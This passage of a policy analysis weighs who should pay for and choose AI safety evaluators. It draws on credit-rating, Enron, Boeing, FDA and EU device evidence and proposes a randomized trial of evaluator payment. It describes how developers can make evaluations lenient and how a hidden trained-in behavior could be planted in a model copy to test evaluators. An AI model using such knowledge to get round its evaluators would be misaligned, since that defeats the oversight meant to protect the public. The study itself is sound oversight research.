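Assigning auditors can also be expensive. The Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* reports that the average audit fee for listed Korean companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won within a few years. New minimum hours for audits explain some of the increase, but companies also complained that they had to pay whatever an assigned auditor demanded. A fixed fee, as in Gujarat, would prevent assigned auditors from setting their own price.

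### When the bond issuer began to pay

Credit rating agencies are a rare case where the same testers switched to a different payer. Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings of how likely a bond was to default. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers, and the difference disappeared afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. The rise saved the average issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, because investors accept a lower return on a bond they think is safer.

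Because the benchmark is Moody's, a general improvement in bond safety can't explain why S&P's ratings rose. They rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. Both findings suggest that S&P was trying to please its new customers.

But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies charging issuers became better and earlier predictors of default, relative to agencies charging investors. The old ratings may have been too low. According to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), agencies also use a company's private information only if the company pays them. The new customers may therefore have both pressured S&P and given it better information. This resembles the argument that AI developers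 show more to auditors they have chosen.

Agencies paid by investors can be biased too, because an investor who already owns a bond prefers a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that raters favour their clients' positions. The bias is smaller when the rated company has sophisticated investors, who can presumably spot a doubtful rating. If business customers paid for AI audits, those that had already built products on a model might not want to hear that it was unsafe.

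Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging bond issuers for ratings. It argues that even among the mortgage-linked bonds at the center of the 2008 crisis, lower-rated bonds defaulted more often over ten years. That shows that the agencies ranked the bonds in roughly the right order, but every grade could still have been too generous. If 20% of the "safest" bonds defaulted and 60% of the "riskiest" did, the order would be right but the top grade would be badly misleading. An AI auditor who has to say whether a model is safe enough to release needs to judge correctly how risky it is, as well as how it ranks against other models.

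### Competition between company-paid raters

Supporters of licensed verifiers for AI expect competition to improve verification methods. Becker and Milbourn tested how competition affected credit ratings when a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare how S&P and Moody's behaved where they had more and less competition. Issuers paid all three agencies throughout.

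The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained more market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after stricter adjustments for differences between companies. The effect was larger for companies with a lot of debt, which care more about their ratings.

The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. When S&P faced little competition, companies it rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe. When it faced strong competition, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

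Becker and Milbourn suggest that rating agencies stay accurate partly to protect their future profits. Competition reduces those profits, so a good reputation becomes less valuable. Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, but the researchers found no sign that it grew faster where demand for ratings was booming or where defaults were harder to predict.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government credit ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators also weakened the tendency to win business with generous ratings. This supports closely supervising licensed AI verifiers, especially if the government wants many of them.

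Letting companies choose their rating agency creates another problem, even when every agency is honest. Agencies make different mistakes, and a company can pick the one whose mistakes favor it. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2010) found that new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to be generous to the issuer. Issuers also often delayed less favorable ratings until after they had sold the bonds. An AI developer could similarly get a favorable report from an honest evaluator by hiring the one whose tests its models usually pass.

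### Enron and Boeing

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after using misleading accounts to hide its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, including $27 million for work other than the audit. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took the expert off the Enron account.

Enron provided less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, so Andersen would have complied with a rule that no client may provide more than 15% of an auditor's income. The partner in charge of the account was under much more pressure than the firm, because his career depended on one large client. A similar cap for AI auditors would have the same weakness if it applied only to the firm and not to the people who sign the reports.

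Other evidence suggests that the amount of business at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The issuer-paid agency gave higher ratings, particularly to companies from which it stood to gain more business.

After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and made a committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor. Three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress required only the lead partners to rotate. Vannutelli notes that the small number of large audit firms has limited what rotation achieves in the United States. Even fewer firms are qualified to audit AI.

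The consulting problem has already appeared in AI. Anthropic is paying Accenture for evaluators who work inside Anthropic, and Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to other companies, according to NPR. An unfavorable evaluation could therefore hurt Accenture's other business with Anthropic, even if the evaluation fee were guaranteed. The announcements of the evaluation deal didn't mention the promotional work.

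The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check and approve the company's designs on the agency's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

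Public employees also failed to catch the problem. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. The group's members drew government salaries and had no stake in Boeing's sales, but they depended on Boeing to tell them how the software worked. Having someone other than the developer pay for AI audits would do little to prevent this kind of failure.

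Congress kept the delegation system but gave the FAA power to approve the Boeing employees who take part, and made it illegal to interfere with their work. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff alternating weeks. If the FAA published how many defects each group found, the comparison would be a simple test of whether an inspector's employer affects the inspection.

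### Reputation and liability

Some testers do stay accurate when the companies they test pay them, and Underwriters Laboratories is the usual example. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. A factory that wants to convince a bank or a foreign customer that it is clean might well pay extra for a credible report.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation works better in a market with few auditors, because each has more to lose. This agrees with Becker and Milbourn's results and is somewhat encouraging for AI. But Andersen was one of only five large accounting firms, and having a great deal to lose evidently didn't restrain the people handling Enron's account. Andersen's clients left within months of the scandal, and a firm of about 85,000 people practically disappeared.

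Weil expects that in AI, developers' preference for lenient verifiers will outweigh concerns about reputation. A developer's business customers might still demand a credible audit if a faulty model could damage their operations, but they would have less reason to pay for evidence about whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

Liability could make up for some of this. When an American company sells shares to the public, investors can sue the auditor that certified its accounts if those accounts were seriously misleading, and the auditor has to prove that it investigated properly. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor has a reason to report findings the company won't like. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed AI verifiers would remove most of that reason.

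### Why an unpaid AI evaluator can still be dependent

Unlike the factory auditors in Gujarat, AI evaluators usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can give its next model to a different evaluator. An accountant with a legal duty to audit a listed company, by contrast, can demand its books.

METR refuses payment from developers for its assessments, but NPR quotes its disclosure that work on unreleased models and free computing "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". That incentive would remain no matter who METR's donors were. It doesn't always deter METR from criticizing developers, since METR has published criticism of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

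Developers can also influence a test without asking for a favorable result. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who complains about a short deadline may get no model to test.

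The short deadline matters because an AI evaluator can be lenient without lying. A lenient auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false number, whereas an AI evaluator can stop after $60 of computing, try only obvious ways around the safeguards, or describe a worrying result as inconclusive. This leniency is harder to detect because each of these might be a reasonable decision in a rushed test. A repeat check therefore has to let the second evaluator choose its own methods and budget.

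Random assignment would also be harder in AI. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, but some AI specialties have only a handful of qualified evaluators, and a developer might have worked with all of them. If a lottery chooses between two evaluators, each knows that it will probably be assigned to the same developer again soon. A larger pool would help, and so would a legal right of access that doesn't depend on the evaluator's last report.

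### A trial that would separate payment from choice

None of these studies changed only the payer while keeping everything else the same. A trial in AI could do so by randomly dividing evaluations into four groups:

- The developer chooses the evaluator and pays.
- The developer chooses the evaluator, but a common fund pays.
- A lottery chooses the evaluator, but the developer pays.
- A lottery chooses the evaluator and a common fund pays.

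The fee, deadline and access would have to be the same in every group. Otherwise, a developer could give its chosen evaluator three weeks and the assigned one four days, and the trial would measure the effect of the extra time. Each developer would also need to appear in all four groups, so that one unusually safe or secretive company didn't distort the comparison.

A second evaluator would then test the same frozen version of the model without knowing who had done the first test, who had paid for it or what the first report said. If the second evaluator found a serious problem that the first hadn't reported, that would count as a miss. Some misses would be honest, because the second team may be luckier or more skilled. But if random assignment worked, honest misses should be about equally common in all four groups, so a large difference between groups would suggest that payment or choice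 had affected the findings.

Organizers could also plant a known fault, such as a hidden behavior trained into a copy of the model. This would measure how carefully evaluators look, but not how willing they are to report bad news, because a developer has little reason to punish an evaluator for finding a fault everybody knows is artificial. So the trial would still need repeat tests of the real model.

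The number of evaluations needed depends on how large the effect is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

evaluations, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of evaluations with a miss in the two groups under comparison. Suppose the effect is as large as in Gujarat, where false passes fell from 29% to about 5%. Then n is about 35, and four groups need 140 evaluations. Six developers that each released three models a year, with four separate tests per model, would provide 72 evaluations a year, so the trial would take about two years.

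If the share fell only from 29% to 20%, each group would need about 354 evaluations, and the trial would take nearly 20 years. It would probably need even more evaluations because results for the same developer are likely to be similar. The trial could therefore detect corruption on the scale of Gujarat's but would probably miss a mild bias. At an assumed $100,000 per test, 144 evaluations and their repeats would cost $28.8 million over two years, which is less than the $34 million a common fund might spend on audits and biology trials in one year.

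The same trial could test whether evaluators' findings change when they depend on developers for access. Organizers could randomly choose half of the evaluators and guarantee them access to a developer's next three models, whatever they reported. The developer would decide whether to give the rest access. Evaluators such as METR, which take no fee from developers, would be the most informative participants, because if they reported more problems when their future access was guaranteed, payment couldn't explain the difference.

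## Whether approval rules keep useful products off the market

Even an honest auditor can hold up a useful product. The best evidence on how often this happens, and how much harm it does, comes from medicines, because American drug companies have needed clearance from the FDA since 1938. An approval rule can delay a product that eventually reaches the market. It can also make testing so expensive that no company develops the product, and that loss is harder to count because no one files an application.

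### Proof that a drug works

Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the FDA that the drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. That year, after the drug thalidomide had caused deformities in European babies, Congress began requiring companies to prove that their drugs did what they claimed as well. It also gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people and removed the 180-day limit.

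Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the change in the law harmed patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To see whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before the law, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the 1960s, so Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law. The United States also fell behind Britain, introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961 but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

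Losing 25 new drugs a year would matter little if none of them worked. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would discover which drugs didn't work and stop prescribing them, so if many of a year's new drugs were useless, their sales should shrink within a few years. Outside hospitals, the drugs introduced just before the law had 14.0% of sales in their categories after one year and 13.6% after four, which suggested that few of them were useless. On this reasoning, one year's new drugs were worth $491 million to patients over time before the law and $82 million after it. The yearly loss of about $400 million was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

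Peltzman then checked this against expert opinion. The American Medical Association published evaluations of individual drugs, and Peltzman counted almost every doubtful remark in them against the drug. By this harsh standard, patients wasted $17.3 million a year on each year's new drugs before the law and $3.4 million after it. If the waste continued forever, it would be worth $173 million and $34 million in total at a 10% interest rate. Subtracting it leaves

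before the law: $491 million − $173 million = $318 million

after the law: $82 million − $34 million = $48 million,

so the law still looks like a bad bargain.

The weakest part of Peltzman's study is its forecast, which rests on 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so the estimated loss depends on the model correctly predicting that the number would have recovered. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, so some of the American decline may have had other causes. Repeat sales are a poor test of whether a drug works, because many patients get better without treatment and their doctors may credit the drug. Clinical trials have control groups for this reason. Peltzman told readers to treat the results as orders of magnitude.

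For AI, it matters more that Peltzman's paper left out drug safety. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, so the study measures the cost of requiring proof of effectiveness and removing the deadline, not the cost of checking for danger. AI audits and dangerous-capability evaluations don't test whether a model is useful. They resemble the 1938 law more than the 1962 one, so Peltzman's tax is a poor guide to what they would cost.

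### Faster review

The user fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate that the faster reviews were worth $7 billion to $11 billion to companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to patients. By their estimate, patients' earlier access to drugs was equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

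Faster review could also have let dangerous drugs through. To estimate the most harm this could have done, Philipson and colleagues attributed to the fee program all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons, and assumed that those drugs had helped nobody. The total was about 56,000 years of life lost, which is 84,000 less than the lowest estimate of the benefit.

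This is good evidence that a better-funded reviewer can save lives by working faster. But the upper limit covers only withdrawn drugs, and a drug can injure many people and stay on sale with a stronger warning. Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, counted serious adverse reactions to drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, adjusting for how many people took each drug and how ill they were. Drugs with faster reviews had more of these reactions. Once Olson accounted for review speed, the fees themselves made little difference, which suggests that the money didn't corrupt the reviewers but that faster reviews may have let more harm through.

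Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied whether drugs approved in the weeks just before the FDA's target dates had more safety problems later, since reviewers might approve a drug to avoid missing the target. The FDA found mistakes in their 2008 study, and Carpenter replied that the agency's own records contained errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, 15% later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

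Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful would change the result substantially. In a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that the drugs involved had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected what they called clear errors in that data set and accounted for other possible causes of safety problems. The relationship between deadlines and safety problems was then neither robust nor statistically significant.

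Newer data renew the suspicion but don't settle it. Among 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events as the rest. Medicines reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many. The quick approvals may have been easy cases, with strong evidence and few side effects, while the difficult ones took all the available time. If so, the drugs approved near a deadline were riskier to begin with, and the deadline didn't cause the problems.

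An AI release condition would need a deadline too. The drug evidence gives some support for letting the evaluator extend it once, for a stated reason, so that an unresolved finding doesn't become an approval on the last day. Funding for evaluators also matters. The FDA's targets came with money for more reviewers, and without it a deadline would only have made the existing ones hurry.

### How strict to be

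Peltzman and Philipson asked whether the FDA's rules did more harm than good overall. A different approach is to calculate how strict the rules should be for each disease. In a typical drug trial, the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work must be no more than 2.5%, whether the drug treats a mild condition or a fatal one.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, replaced that fixed limit with one that minimizes expected harm to patients. They gave each disease a severity score between 0 (perfect health) and 1 (death):

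severity = (yearly deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (yearly deaths + people living with the disease).

This is roughly what a patient loses if the FDA rejects a drug that works. The researchers scored the side effects of an ineffective drug at 0.07 for every disease. They then found the trial size and approval threshold that minimized expected harm, counting patients who receive an inferior treatment during the trial as well as afterwards.

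| Disease | Severity | Best limit on the chance of approving a useless drug | Patients needed in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

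The usual 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

These figures assume that half of all drugs entering such a trial work, and the answer is sensitive to that. For a trial of a given size, the lowest expected harm comes from approving the drug when

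(how much likelier the data are if it works) > (chance it's useless × 0.07) ÷ (chance it works × severity).

With even odds, the right-hand side for pancreatic cancer is 0.07 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.1, so the FDA should approve the drug unless the data favor "useless" by more than ten to one. If only one candidate in ten works, the right-hand side is nine times as large, about 0.9, and the data must be nearly neutral or favor the drug. In a trial of the same size, the best limit then falls from 28% to about 9%, which is still well above 2.5%. A regulator who ignored the odds would therefore approve far too many useless cancer drugs. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the FDA could estimate the odds better than anyone else because it sees evidence from every company.

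The FDA already treats urgent drugs differently. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, more than half of approved products used a special designation or a faster route. More than one in ten of the drugs approved since 1992 used a route that accepts indirect evidence, such as a shrinking tumor, in place of longer survival. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of a different statistical threshold in the published descriptions of these programs.

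The same reasoning counts against using one pass mark for every AI model. A false alarm does more harm when it concerns a model that could speed up cancer research than when it concerns a slightly better chatbot. Missing a danger is far worse if the model can help build a virus than if it can only write convincing spam. However, Montazerhodjat and Lo could take their figures for deaths and disability from national health statistics, while an AI regulator would have to guess the equivalent figures for a disaster that has never happened.

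### What it costs to reach approval

Drug approval is expensive mainly because of the trials. The economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, using confidential data from ten companies, put the average cost of developing an approved drug at about $2.6 billion in 2013 dollars. Nearly half of that is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Actual spending, including on drugs that failed, was about $1.4 billion, and human trials made up $965 million of it, or 69%. DiMasi's research center at Tufts University receives money from drug companies, which benefit from a high figure when defending their prices.

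RAND researchers reached lower figures in 2025 by estimating the cost of trials from their size and length. For 38 drugs approved in 2019, the median development cost was $708 million and the mean was $1.3 billion, again counting failures and the return to investors. A few very expensive drugs explain most of the difference between the median and the mean. On either estimate, the FDA's $4.6 million application fee is less than 1% of the development cost.

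A rule that imposes costs this high can prevent a drug from being developed. If trials will cost $100 million and a rare disease has too few patients to earn that back, no company will develop the drug, even if it would work. AI audits cost far less. The $965 million that the companies DiMasi studied spent on human trials per approved drug would pay for nearly a thousand AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. One such audit won't stop a frontier developer, but a university or a small company that adapts an existing model might well give up, so the threshold at which the rule applies probably affects innovation more than the price of the audit does.

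### Medical devices and the shortage of assessors

For many years, the United States required large clinical trials of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open, while Europe accepted much less evidence. European doctors could therefore choose from more stents, and got them sooner, but knew less about how well each one worked.

Matthew Grennan and Robert Town used this difference to estimate how much testing is worthwhile. In their model, testing harms patients by delaying new stents and keeping some off the market, but it also helps doctors avoid bad ones. They estimated that Europe would have benefited from requiring somewhat more testing. This tempers Peltzman's finding that the information from testing has little value. But the study covers only one type of device, and doctors put stents into so many patients that they could learn from experience unusually fast.

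Europe then required more evidence, under a regulation that it adopted in 2017 and began to apply in 2021. The reform followed a scandal in which a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone. European device makers apply to a "notified body" instead of a government agency. They choose and pay this body, usually a private company, which checks the device and issues a certificate. The regulation made every notified body requalify under stricter standards, and fewer qualified than had worked under the old rules. It also required new certificates for devices that had been on sale for years.

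There were too few assessors for the work. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, while more than 20,000 old certificates were still in use, most due to expire by May 2024. In a survey that year by the industry group MedTech Europe, about half of the companies said they planned to drop some of their products. Industry groups have an interest in making rules look harmful, and the companies may not have followed through on their plans. But hospitals were also worried, especially about devices that few patients need, such as heart catheters for newborn babies, because sales of these devices may not justify a new certificate. In March 2023, the European Union extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

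AI regulation could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a law requires a two-month audit before every release, and the only four qualified teams can complete 24 audits a year between them. Six developers with three releases each need 18, so nobody waits long. Ten such developers need 30, which leaves six releases waiting at the end of the first year. After three years, 18 are waiting, and a new applicant waits nine months for its two-month audit to begin. Paying more for each audit would not shorten the queue until somebody had trained more auditors.

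Regulators can shorten a queue by exempting products that resemble an approved one. Most American medical devices that need clearance take this route, and their makers have to show only that the new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. The European code for AI has a similar exemption from outside evaluation. But small differences can add up. The FDA cleared DePuy's metal hip replacement this way, without requiring a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 after an unusually large share of patients needed a second operation.

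### Drugs that wait for somebody else's test

Some drugs help only patients whose disease has a particular genetic or chemical feature. Doctors find these patients using a companion diagnostic, a test that regulators approve for use with a specific drug. The breast cancer drug Herceptin works on tumors with too much of the protein HER2, and the FDA approved the drug and a HER2 test on the same day in 1998.

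The arrangement closely resembles an AI release condition, because a company may be unable to sell a finished product until somebody else's test is ready. The drug company usually pays to develop the test, often through a contract with a diagnostics company, because it has far more to gain. A year's supply of a cancer drug can cost over $100,000, while a test may bring in a few hundred dollars per patient. Once both are on sale, the patient's insurer or health service pays for each test.

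A drug can be kept off the market because the test needed to select patients for it isn't ready. In 2010, the FDA considered omacetaxine for leukemia patients with a mutation that made other drugs fail, but laboratories were using different, unvalidated methods to find the mutation. The FDA's advisers voted 7 to 1 that the company needed a validated test first, and the agency declined to approve the drug. Omacetaxine reached the market in October 2012, for leukemia patients whom doctors could identify without a mutation test.

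FDA policy allows a drug for a serious disease to go on sale before its companion diagnostic test is approved if patients have no satisfactory alternative and the likely benefit outweighs the risk of treating the wrong people. The FDA approved larotrectinib, which treats tumors with a rare genetic fault, in November 2018, but didn't approve the matching test until October 2020. In the meantime, laboratories had other ways to look for the fault. An AI law could include a similar exception, allowing developers to release a very useful model to some users while evaluators finished a missing test. The exception would be much harder to justify if the missing test were for a danger to the public, because the leukemia and tumor patients mainly risked their own health.

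An inaccurate test causes problems even when it is ready on time. In 2007, nine years after Herceptin's approval, American cancer doctors and pathologists estimated that about 20% of HER2 tests might be wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients would benefit from a drug, and a test misclassifies 10% of each group. The test would miss 20 patients who would benefit and select 80 who wouldn't, so nearly a third of the 260 people given the drug would get no benefit.

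The problem gets worse when the thing the test looks for is rare. In the invented example earlier, 1% of models were dangerous, and the test caught 60% of those and wrongly stopped 5% of safe ones. That test passed the decision rule, but out of 10,000 models it would stop 60 dangerous ones and 495 safe ones, so about nine in ten of the models it stopped would be safe. A second, more careful test of the models that failed the first would therefore be worth a good deal of money.

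### The models that waited in 2026

The evidence from AI is still limited. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic disabled both. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the government let some "trusted" American organizations regain access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on July 1.

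The suspension lasted 19 days. If Fable 5 was worth an extra $10 million a day to its users and Anthropic, as in the invented example, the suspension cost them $190 million. The real figure is unknown. A withdrawal probably costs more per day than a delay before release, because customers who have already built the model into their work suddenly have to replace it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The government in effect ran an approval process, but after the release and without a published standard. Under the terms of Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and on the release of future models, and to report malicious activity. These terms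 don't show whether officials tested the models, or what result would have kept them off the market.

OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government "picking the customers".

Both cases are evidence that the American government can delay a frontier model, which is what opponents of approval rules fear. They are weaker evidence that testing causes delay, since no developer in either case had to wait because a specified test took too long. The voluntary federal testing scheme gives officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. This may add no delay if developers are still running their own tests during that time, but a finished model that has to wait the full 30 days loses more than a quarter of the typical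 110 days between major releases.

So far, there is better evidence of tests giving way to the release date, as SecureBio's did with OpenAI's Astra model.

### How far the drug evidence applies to AI

A new drug takes about eight years to get from its first human trial to approval, while most AI evaluations take days or weeks. But AI models are also replaced much sooner. A six-month delay uses up 4% of the 12 years a drug might sell under patent, while an eight-week laboratory trial of an AI model uses up half of the 110 days before the next major model. A delay of a few weeks can therefore matter as much to an AI developer as a year's delay does to a drug company.

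The public usually loses less when an AI model is delayed, because people can keep using the previous one. A patient with an untreatable disease may have nothing to take while the FDA reviews a new drug. The public's loss from AI delays would grow if they accumulated. A developer that couldn't start training a model until its last one was approved would fall a few weeks further behind with each release.

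AI models' short time on the market also limits what anyone can learn after release. Doctors may discover a drug's rare side effect in its fifth year of sales, and that knowledge can still help millions of later patients. By the time researchers understand how people misuse an AI model, its developer may have replaced it twice. The new model might share the fault, but someone would have to test it to find out.

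Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist behind the deadline studies, and Carson Ezell considered the comparison in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a system in which the government grants licenses based at least partly on experiments it requires. They expect it to fit frontier AI poorly if lawmakers simply copy it from medicine, and give four reasons.

One difficulty with approving AI models is defining the product. A pill contains the same molecule when a patient swallows it as it did in the trial. But a customer can retrain an AI model, connect it to a laboratory robot or run a thousand copies together, and the approved model may then do things that nobody tested. The FDA faces a milder form of this problem with medical software that uses AI. It now lets a maker describe planned updates and approves the plan together with the product, so those updates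 don't need new applications. This works best when the maker controls the updates, and a developer loses that control after publishing a model's weights.

The harms of frontier AI are also less certain than those of drugs. Drug reviewers can't predict every side effect, but they know how to count deaths and liver failures. Experts disagree about which disasters frontier AI could cause, so a trial might measure the wrong harms.

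Carpenter and Ezell also note that the risks can spread from one person or system to another, and that responsibility is divided. A criminal might use an app that one company built on another's model and ran in a third company's data center. Licensing the model's developer controls only part of that chain.

They suggest that governments could learn from less demanding rules first, while evaluators improve their tests, but they don't conclude that approval regulation is impossible. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable and argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation, but it also lists several steps that should come before any government applies it to frontier models. The United States has acted in the opposite order, blocking two models before it had published a standard for approving them.

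The spread of harm is also the main reason not to apply Peltzman's results to AI. Peltzman measured a drug's value by what patients and their doctors were willing to keep buying, which can work when the person who takes a bad drug is the one who suffers. But a dangerous AI model may satisfy its customers while harming other people. The customers' subscriptions would show how useful the model was, but not the risk to everyone else.

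## Who bears the cost in the end

A compulsory audit fee or a levy on developers works much like a tax. Fullerton and Metcalf explain in *Tax Incidence* that a tax can raise prices for consumers, lower wages for workers or reduce returns for investors. Who bears the cost depends heavily on whether the charge grows with each sale or is fixed regardless of sales.

### Charges per use and fixed charges

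Suppose a government pays for testing with a charge of $1 on every million tokens that developers sell. Developers would like to add the whole dollar to their prices, but some customers would then buy less. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price they receive rises by 1%. For a small charge in a competitive market,

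buyers' share of the charge = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand).

If the elasticity of supply is 4.5 and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, buyers bear 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 1.5) = 75% of the charge. For each dollar charged, the price rises by 75 cents and developers absorb the other 25 cents. Eisenhauer (2022), in *Price Elasticity, Tax Incidence, and Sales Volume*, expresses the same rule as a ratio. Here, buyers bear three times as much as sellers because they respond a third as strongly to a change in price.

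If somebody publishes a good free model that customers can run themselves, and the elasticity of demand rises to 13.5, buyers bear only 4.5 ÷ 18 = 25% of the dollar. According to EconPort's *Elasticity and the Incidence of a Tax*, the burden falls more heavily on the side with "the least attractive options elsewhere". Collecting the dollar from customers instead of developers wouldn't change the split, because customers would offer developers less.

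Frontier AI has only a few large sellers, so the formula is a rough guide. A monopolist with a constant cost per token and a straight-line demand curve would pass on half the charge to its customers.

A fixed charge, such as $1 million for a yearly audit, doesn't change which price is most profitable. Suppose a developer's yearly profit is $30 million if it charges $20 a month and $28 million if it charges $22. The audit reduces those profits to $29 million and $27 million, so $20 is still the better price and the shareholders bear the fee. A developer that had been keeping prices low to attract customers might raise them anyway, but the audit doesn't make a price increase more profitable.

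The fixed charge does affect who enters the market. Suppose five start-ups expect yearly profits of $0.4 million, $0.8 million, $2 million, $5 million and $10 million before paying for an audit. If the audit costs $1 million, the first two stay out. They never pay the fee, but their founders lose a business and potential customers have fewer suppliers to choose from. The other three face less competition and may charge more, so customers can end up bearing part of the fixed cost.

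A fee for every release mainly affects how often developers update their models. If an update would add $700,000 of profit and testing it costs $1 million, the developer will save it for the next big release. The delay does little harm if the update adds a new voice, but it could do a lot if the update fixes a security flaw. Security fixes bring in little revenue, so a per-release fee needs an exemption for urgent ones.

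### Developers, their customers and everyone else

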